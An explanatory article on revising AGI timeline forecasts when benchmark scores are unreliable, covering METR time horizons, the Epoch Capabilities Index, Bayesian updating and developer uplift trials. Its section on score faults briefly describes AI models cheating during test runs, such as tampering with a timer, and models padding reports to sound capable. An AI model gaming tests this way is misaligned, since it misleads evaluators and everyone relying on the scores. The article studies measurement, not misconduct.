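# Revising AGI timelines when benchmark results are unreliable

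## AGI timelines and the tests they rest on

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, will arrive. Forecasters can't directly measure how far away AGI is, so they infer it from things they can measure, especially benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Scores can mislead if, for example, a model saw the answers in training or the benchmark has too few hard tasks to separate the best models. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much to trust each new result.

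### What a timeline states

A usable timeline names a milestone and gives a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches it. The choice of milestone matters, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters use "AGI" to mean a much more demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher falls between the two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers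 in the world without AI.

Forecasters usually summarise the distribution by its median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research and development, and mid-2028 as the 25th percentile. That places a quarter of the probability before mid-2028, another quarter between then and early 2031, and the remaining half after that. Such a long right tail is typical. One reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, so later dates spread out. News that pushes a forecast later can therefore also make the forecaster less certain.

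Two people can expect the same events and still give different dates for AGI. If both expect the Automated Coder in 2028 and TED-AI in 2031, but one calls the first "AGI" and the other the second, they will seem to be three years apart. People can also have a real disagreement about the gap between milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of faster automation in AI research need not change a forecast of superintelligence, because people with long timelines expect the bottleneck to come afterwards, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI research. Forecasts also assume different conditions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who shares their view of the technology but allows for a government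 slowdown will give later dates.

### What goes into a forecast

Computing power is one of the older inputs to AGI forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) traces its use to the "bio-anchors" framework of Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which related the computation needed to train a model to the length of the tasks it would have to master to transform the world. The AI Futures Project's model still uses "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in software. To estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires, the forecasters need another indicator, such as a benchmark trend. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated a trend measured by the evaluation group METR to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered that trend, despite its flaws,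 the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

By August 2026 the group had added two more indicators. One is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. In the simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo puts coding uplift at 2x, assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and guesses that the Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The other indicator is the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI capability explained below.

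The group also relies on judgement. It gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research soon, reasoning that if nobody in those companies expected it by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Personal impressions of the AI models also affect the forecasts. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog listing considerations outside the forecasting model's explicit parameters, the writer guessed that their biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents were from the milestone.

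These inputs overlap more than they appear to in the list. The revenue method uses an index built from benchmark scores, and a forecaster's impression of a model is based partly on the scores published with it. A fault in the benchmarks can therefore affect a forecast in several ways.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published its method in March 2025. Its central measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

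The work starts with a suite of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a program that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to write code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

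METR times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks. They get broadly the same instructions as the model and have no prior knowledge of the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it adopted in January 2026.

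METR next runs the model on the same tasks, currently six times each, and marks every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look at runs that show signs of cheating before they settle the marks. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives a probability of success for each task length:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which β · (log h − log t) is about 1.39, and a flatter curve puts it further below h. In the revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were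 four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes.

Time horizons are easy to misread. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

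The trend comes from plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. In their revised paper, the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

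METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, re-estimated the trend with the enlarged suite. The last two columns below are calculated from the enlarged-suite doubling times. The final column extrapolates from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on that suite to 167 hours, a month of human work.

| Models counted | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year | Time to a one-month horizon |
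|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older estimates for the earliest models) | 3.6x | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | 15 months |

The doubling time of "roughly four months" that many people now quote matches the trend for models released since 2023 on the enlarged suite. Using only models released since 2024 gives a little under four months on the original suite and about three on the enlarged one. Even if the scores are sound, the choice of starting year moves the projected date of a one-month horizon by more than a year.

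A forecaster must also decide what horizon the milestone requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought the Automated Coder would require from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland and colleagues have since counted the need to choose a horizon among the method's "huge weaknesses", and doubt that any finite horizon clearly corresponds to the milestone.

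### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between pupils who sat different exams of unequal difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and sets the expected score at σ(α · (C − D)), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all these values at once from the published scores. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Between ECI 140 and 150, it rises from 25% to 72% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI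 but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has the same difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They concede that no single number really captures a model's abilities. Still, their capability estimates tracked METR's time horizons fairly well (R² of 0.85), and at the index's launch a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Because the index combines so many tests, an ECI value has no meaning in human terms by itself.

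### How scores go wrong

How much a doubtful benchmark score should change a timeline depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if AI has really advanced than if it has not. Some of the faults that weaken scores as evidence make them too high, while others make them too low.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises scores because a model trained on a maths problem and its solution can answer that problem correctly but fail on a new one of the same kind. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason.

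Tuning a model to a benchmark also raises scores, even when no answers have leaked. A developer might train five versions of a model and release the one that scores best on a well-known coding benchmark, and that score will tend to overstate the model's general coding ability. This problem also affects the ECI, which Epoch AI warns may overestimate some models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively.

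A model cheats when it raises its score during a test run by breaking the task's rules or exploiting a fault in the test. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. Cheating inflates the score if the testers miss it, and if they catch it, the score depends on how they count the run.

A benchmark is saturated when models have solved most of its tasks. Saturation hides progress on an ordinary benchmark. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, although o3 is clearly the better model. Saturation can make a model's time horizon estimate too high or too low, because without tasks that the model fails, METR can't determine the upper end of the range. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to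 1,268 minutes. The enlarged suite, with 31 such tasks, narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729 minutes. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes that suite as nearly saturated too, and METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results from a suite with much longer tasks.

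Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability people take it to measure. When validity is weak, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a score even if the model got it without cheating. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Weak validity usually makes models look more capable at real jobs than they are, because test tasks are tidier. But a poorly chosen software set-up can make a model look less capable than it is. When METR ran the same tasks on two set-ups, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly worse on one of them.

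The effect of such a gap on a timeline depends on whether the gap stays constant. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds more widely, then even if every horizon were exaggerated tenfold, models would reach a given horizon only 3.3 doublings later than projected, which is about 23 months at the 207-day rate or 14 months at the 131-day rate. An exaggeration that grows from one model to the next would cause a larger error, because it would distort the doubling time.

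## How much an unreliable score should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a forecaster should revise. In its odds form, the forecaster takes the odds they gave a hypothesis before seeing a result and multiplies them by the result's likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. Contamination, tuning to the test and cheating matter to a timeline because they bring the ratio closer to 1.

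### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast AI progress has a 30% probability and slow progress 70%, or odds of 3 to 7. A new model then makes a large jump on a benchmark. On a clean test, such a jump has an 80% probability if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 12 to 7, and the probability of fast progress rises to 63%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance of gaming, meaning here that leaked answers, tuning or cheating determined the result. A gamed test shows a jump 90% of the time, whether progress is fast or slow. The probabilities of a jump are then:

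- if progress is fast, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85
- if progress is slow, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The ratio is only about 1.5, and the forecast rises to 40%.

The right forecast is 63% if the test was clean and 30% if it was gamed. Gamed tests show jumps more often than clean ones, so seeing a jump should raise the probability of gaming from 50% to 70%. Weighting the clean forecast by 30% and the gamed forecast by 70% gives 40% again. Weighting them equally would give 47%, which is too high because it ignores the jump as evidence of gaming.

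The example is a version of a model from the philosophy of science. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) analyses an instrument that is either fully reliable or "no better than a randomizer", where the scientist doesn't know which. Here, a gamed benchmark is a randomiser that gives a high score nine times out of ten.

Forecasters usually have to guess the chance that a score was gamed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works consistently across types of leak and stages of training. Forecasters can therefore rarely rule out contamination, even though many high scores are free of it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes treating a score and how much confidence to place in it as separate quantities, since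 a higher score can be less credible.

If investigators later prove that the test was gamed, the forecast should go back to 30%, but no lower, because a gamed test was equally likely to show the jump under both hypotheses. A forecaster who took the jump at face value then has to come down from 63%, while one who allowed for gaming comes down from 40%. The drop from 63% only corrects an earlier mistake, although it looks like a response to bad news about AI progress.

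### High scores and low scores

The possibility of gaming does much less damage to a disappointing result. If the model makes no jump, the forecast falls almost as far on the doubtful test as on the clean one:

| Result | Ratio, clean test | Forecast | Ratio, 50% chance of gaming | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 4 | 63% | about 1.5 | 40% |
| No jump | 1/4 | 10% | 1/3 | 12.5% |

A gamed test usually shows a jump, so a test that shows none was probably clean (86%, in this example). Someone who thinks developers inflate their scores should therefore discount high scores heavily and low scores only a little, rather than ignore the benchmark altogether.

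This asymmetry depends on the fault pushing scores up. One reason to expect that it usually does is that AI companies have little incentive to retire a flawed benchmark that makes their models look good, as *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues. Another is that developers can choose which results to publish (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025, *Benchmarking is Broken*). But some faults lower scores. A model can lose marks it deserved when the answer key is wrong, and San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. If a fault only lowers scores, the asymmetry reverses, so low scores lose most of their weight and high scores keep theirs.

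### Several benchmarks with the same fault

Looking at more benchmarks helps a forecaster less if they can all go wrong together. The table below extends the example to several benchmarks that all show a jump. In the middle column, each benchmark independently has a 50% chance of having been gamed. In the last column, there is a single 50% chance that all of them were gamed, for instance because the developer trained on a large collection of leaked questions.

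| Benchmarks showing a jump | Forecast, separate faults | Forecast, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 61% | 42% |
| 5 | 79% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 36% |

Ten benchmarks with a shared fault are slightly weaker evidence than one. Even if progress is fast, ten clean tests would all show a jump only 11% of the time, compared with 35% for ten gamed tests. A perfect run of good results therefore raises the probability that the tests were gamed. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, confidence in a hypothesis can likewise fall when one doubtful instrument gives a second favourable report, about a different consequence of the hypothesis.

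Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating an unreliable source as a randomiser. The objection applies to benchmarks, because a leak that raises one score tends to raise related scores too. Allowing for this in the example makes the extra benchmarks even weaker evidence. If gamed benchmarks always move together, five jumps leave the forecast at 37%. Real sets of benchmarks probably fall between the two columns, since they share some, but not all, training data and incentives.

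### When gaming is linked to the pace of progress

So far the example has assumed that gaming is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. Bovens and Hartmann make the corresponding assumption in their basic model, and consider it plausible as long as the reasons for trusting the instrument are unrelated to the hypothesis. With AI benchmarks, the two may well be related.

Developers with little real progress to show may tune their models more heavily to the tests. Suppose the chance of gaming is 70% if progress is slow and 30% if it is fast. A jump in scores then raises the forecast only to 34%, and proof of gaming lowers it to 16%, well below where it started.

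Gaming could instead be more likely when progress is fast, because finding and exploiting a fault in a test takes some skill. If the chance of gaming is 70% when progress is fast and 30% when it is slow, a jump in the score raises the forecast to 48%, and proof of gaming raises it further, to 50%. This case fits cheating during a test run better than it fits leaked answers, which a weak model can memorise. It is one reason a forecaster can't simply throw out a result like GPT-5.6 Sol's, for which the competing estimates depended on how the testers counted cheating.

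### Level and trend

Timelines depend on how capable models are now and on how quickly they are improving. Inflated scores distort these in different ways.

Correcting a constant exaggeration of time horizons only delays the forecast dates, as in the earlier tenfold example. For an exaggeration by a factor of k, the delay is log₂(k) doublings. With a six-month doubling time, that is 6 months for a twofold exaggeration and 12 months for a fourfold one, however far away the target is.

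A very large factor can still move a forecast by years. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, although horizons in other domains have grown at similar rates. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly three to four years at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. A forecaster who applied the software horizons directly to on-screen office work would be too early by about that much.

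When the exaggeration grows over time, its growth rate adds to the true one. If the true horizon doubles every six months and the exaggeration doubles every year, the measured horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months. Starting from an accurate horizon of five hours, a one-month horizon of 167 hours is about five doublings away. Extrapolating the measured trend gives 20 months, but reaching that horizon would take 30. For a target ten doublings away, the error is 20 months. If testers then stopped the exaggeration from growing, the measured doubling time would return to six months, and progress would seem to slow even though its true rate had not changed.

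*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that contamination makes the apparent rate of progress diverge from the real one. Test design can have the same effect without any leak. Wohnig and colleagues point to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions whose organisers kept only those that five chosen models had failed. That puts the five at a disadvantage, so the next model tested will seem to have improved on them more than it has.

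A fault that stays the same can also make progress look smaller than it is. *UniCode* (2025), a paper on evaluating code reasoning, treats a benchmark as a mixture of reliable and unreliable tasks. If a share α of the tasks is unreliable, and models pass those with probability q whatever their ability, a model with true accuracy p should score (1 − α)p + αq. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are unreliable and models pass them 90% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 50% will score 58%, and one with 70% will score 74%. Both scores are too high, but the measured gain is 16 points when the real gain is 20.

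METR's own data include errors that change the slope of the trend. Until March 2026, its curve-fitting included a penalty term that tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making growth look faster than it was (METR 2026). Enlarging the task suite had a similar effect. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Most of the new figures were within the old margins of error, but together they shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so neither suite's doubling time can be treated as the correct one.

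METR's long-run trend is better evidence than a recent change in its slope, because errors in the estimated human times for tasks are likely to distort the long-run trend less. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the human times for its longest tasks by a factor of two, and the error built up evenly across that range, it would add only one doubling to 13. The same error concentrated in a single year could turn three doublings into four, which would look like a marked acceleration. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged suite. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised the concern that errors in the estimated times could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

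### Random error

Random error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so high and low scores lose the same amount of weight as evidence. In the worked example, suppose the test result is a coin toss half the time. A jump then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and a missing jump has the inverse, so the forecast moves to 44% after a jump and 19% without one.

Random error in benchmark scores widens the range of dates in a timeline. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in either direction. That is one doubling of the time horizon, or a little over four months if horizons double every 131 days. The error bars for Claude Opus 4.5 were wider, and a METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether its "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Paying attention only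 to record scores can still turn random error into a bias, because record scores are more likely than others to be too high by chance.

Uncertainty about the trend widens a forecast much more. When Kwa and colleagues announced their results in March 2025, they were fairly confident only that time horizons were doubling between one and four times a year. Five doublings would take five years at the slow end of that range and 15 months at the fast end. The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to METR's measurements and finds that they match past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, the parameter that sets how quickly growth in time horizons speeds up can by itself move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating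 that parameter.

### Do scores have a unit?

The example also depends on "a large jump" and "fast progress" having definite meanings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing measures of AI can't support such claims. Benchmarks can rank models, since a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying skill. But measuring whether progress is speeding up requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. Test scores don't work this way. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four.

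Lewis thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't solve the problem, because its units come from an assumption. Epoch's S-shaped curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one step and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line instead, and that it fitted the scores just as well. He accepts that the choice of curve barely changes the broad trend. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, because without it the index only ranks models.

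Time horizons measure AI capability in hours of human labour, which may not be proportional to capability. In Lewis's figures, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady improvement in AI would make time horizons grow exponentially. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a related doubt about whether tasks as different as digging a canal and persuading a head of state to end a war can share a unit of difficulty.

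This matters most for claims that progress has accelerated. The index and METR's time horizons both show a speed-up in 2024, but Lewis thinks a single artefact could explain both. Around the time reasoning models appeared, test-makers introduced many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. In METR's suite, the speed-up begins roughly where models finish the very short tasks and move on to longer ones. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, and the data would also fit a real acceleration. But if he is right, the two measures share a fault, and their agreement adds little to the evidence for acceleration.

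The best reply is that a forecaster needs dates and doesn't have to know how much capability each point on a scale represents. If a model's time horizon passes one month in March 2029, the date is the same whether one plots hours, the logarithm of hours or any other scale that keeps the order the same. A commenter on Lewis's post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, made a practical version of this point, saying that engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. Even a natural unit doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, but another commenter observed that Anthropic's revenue, if the trend continued, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

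The reply works for a threshold that models have already crossed. For one they haven't, the forecaster has to choose the scale on which to extend the trend as a straight line. Suppose the horizons in four successive half-years are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Extending the trend on a logarithmic scale gives 16 hours for the next value, while repeating the latest gain of 4 hours gives 12. Kwa and colleagues have a good empirical reason to choose the logarithmic scale, because the points had stayed close to a straight line on it for six years. Lewis doesn't object to extending a trend to a threshold, but he points out that the forecaster must still show that crossing it would bring about the outcome that matters.

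A forecaster can avoid needing a unit of capability by replacing "progress is fast" with a dated outcome, such as "the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028". The likelihood ratio is then the probability of the score if the milestone arrives by that date, divided by the probability of the score if it doesn't. Estimating those probabilities still takes judgement.

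## Developers' impressions against benchmark scores and a controlled trial

In March 2025 Dean Valentine, co-founder of a start-up that uses AI to find security flaws in software, published an essay called "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". He no longer trusted benchmark scores as a guide to AI progress and planned to rely on his own experience of the models instead.

Valentine's company had been working since June 2024 on a tool that searches large codebases for flaws, a job that firms otherwise pay human testers to do. Within three months, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team replaced GPT-4o with it in parts of the tool, results on their own benchmark improved so much that the benchmark began to saturate. The new model also made fewer basic mistakes and described the flaws better. The team then tried almost every major release that promised an improvement.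 An October update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped a little, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped less. The other models, including OpenAI's reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), made no significant difference to the team's benchmark or to their developers' ability to find new bugs. Published benchmark scores kept rising during this period. Founders of AI start-ups in other industries told Valentine that they had noticed the same thing.

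He considered three explanations. The first was that AI companies were cheating by training on the test questions and their answers. They had strong incentives to exaggerate, nobody had ever faced legal consequences for it, and nearly all the benchmarks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had public test sets. He guessed that cheating was part of the answer. The second was that benchmarks didn't track usefulness. Most of them resembled exams of short puzzles, so they missed weaknesses that matter at work, such as a model's inability to recall what it learned half an hour earlier unless it had written it down.

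Finally, the models might be capable enough but trained to sound smart. Valentine's customers had more security alerts than they could handle and wanted to hear only about flaws that affected a live service. Even with this explained in the prompt, the models kept reporting "potential" problems in harmless code. Someone chatting with a model can ignore such padding, but it causes failures in a larger system that acts on the model's reports.

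Valentine decided to base his timelines mainly on his experiences in Cursor, an AI code editor, and on how well models handled long tasks like those one might give an employee. Among benchmarks, he planned to look almost exclusively at ones like Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a model has to play through a whole video game.

### Replies to the essay

Several commenters doubted that the labs were cheating. One cited the search company Kagi, which tests models on questions it keeps private. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on Kagi's test and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44%, and the overall ranking was similar to those on better-known benchmarks. If leaked answers explained most of the public gains, the newer models should have done much worse on unseen questions. Another commenter replied that Kagi's questions were also short, self-contained puzzles. The private test is therefore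 evidence against cheating but not against Valentine's second explanation.

A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company had several defences against test questions leaking into training data and didn't deliberately train on test answers. Questions could still leak by accident, because papers and blog posts reprint them without marking them as test material. The employee also conceded that the company did "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning that it tuned its models to them, and thought that benchmarks had largely stopped predicting usefulness. The concession is more credible than the denial of deliberate training because it went against the company's interest.

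Other replies questioned Valentine's impressions. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI's o1 was a poor agent without specially adapted software, and that benchmarks of multi-step work already showed this. A developer who worked on the same security problem had also seen little benefit from the reasoning models, but couldn't tell whether they lacked the ability or needed different prompts. Valentine hadn't tried GPT-4.5, because it cost too much to deploy.

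All these faults make new models look worse than they are. A tool that engineers have adjusted around one model favours that model, so a disappointing result from its successor is weaker evidence than an improvement would be. Benchmarks usually have the opposite problem, with high scores being weaker evidence than low ones.

Impressions also differ from job to job. Someone at a market research firm wrote in the same discussion that, in about six months, the firm had gone from a short training session on free chatbots to tools that could automate around half its work for $50 per person a month. Both that writer and Valentine may have described their own work accurately. A forecaster needs to know how typical each job is, but the people reporting impressions usually don't know.

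### METR's trial of experienced developers

Valentine had his own benchmark to check his impressions against, but most users don't, and their impressions can be far wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, taking about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the models that Valentine's company had found most useful. Because the developers defined each task before the toss, AI couldn't appear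 to raise their output just by leading them to split the work into smaller pieces.

The last column below converts each change in completion time into a speed relative to working without AI.

| Estimate | Change in completion time | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
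| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

After the study, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down. They overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5. Yet they were good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They were probably better at predicting task times than at judging AI's effect because developers regularly find out how long a task took, but never see themselves do the same task with and without AI.

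Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects and the developers' deep knowledge of them. The trial doesn't give a general figure for AI's effect in early 2025, because many programmers work in unfamiliar code or on small new projects, where AI could have sped them up even then.

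The trial lends some support to Valentine's view of benchmarks, since AI helped less with real work than its scores suggested. But it casts doubt on his alternative. His impressions were more pessimistic than the scores, while the developers' impressions were too optimistic, so a forecaster can't correct impressions by always adjusting them in the same direction.

An error of this size matters to any forecast that starts from uplift. Kokotajlo's simple calculation, which starts from a coding uplift of 2x, puts the Automated Coder 21 months away. If 2x were too high by a factor of 1.5, the true uplift would be 1.33x and the calculation would give 29 months. A true uplift of 1.1x would give 38 months. Small errors in the uplift have large effects because the calculation uses only the part above 1.

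### Measuring uplift once developers depend on AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers these data only very weak evidence of how much more.

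Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so its estimates are probably too low. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

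Their reluctance is evidence that they valued the tools, but it doesn't show how much time the tools saved. Some participants in the first trial said working with AI took less effort, and people may well prefer an easier way of working even if it is no faster.

Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%, which is likely too high because it is the highest of many noisy estimates.

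By November 2026 METR was trying a design that didn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model released about four months later. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot compared two models, so it didn't measure how much either one helps relative to no AI. It also covered a single task with an easily measured goal, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

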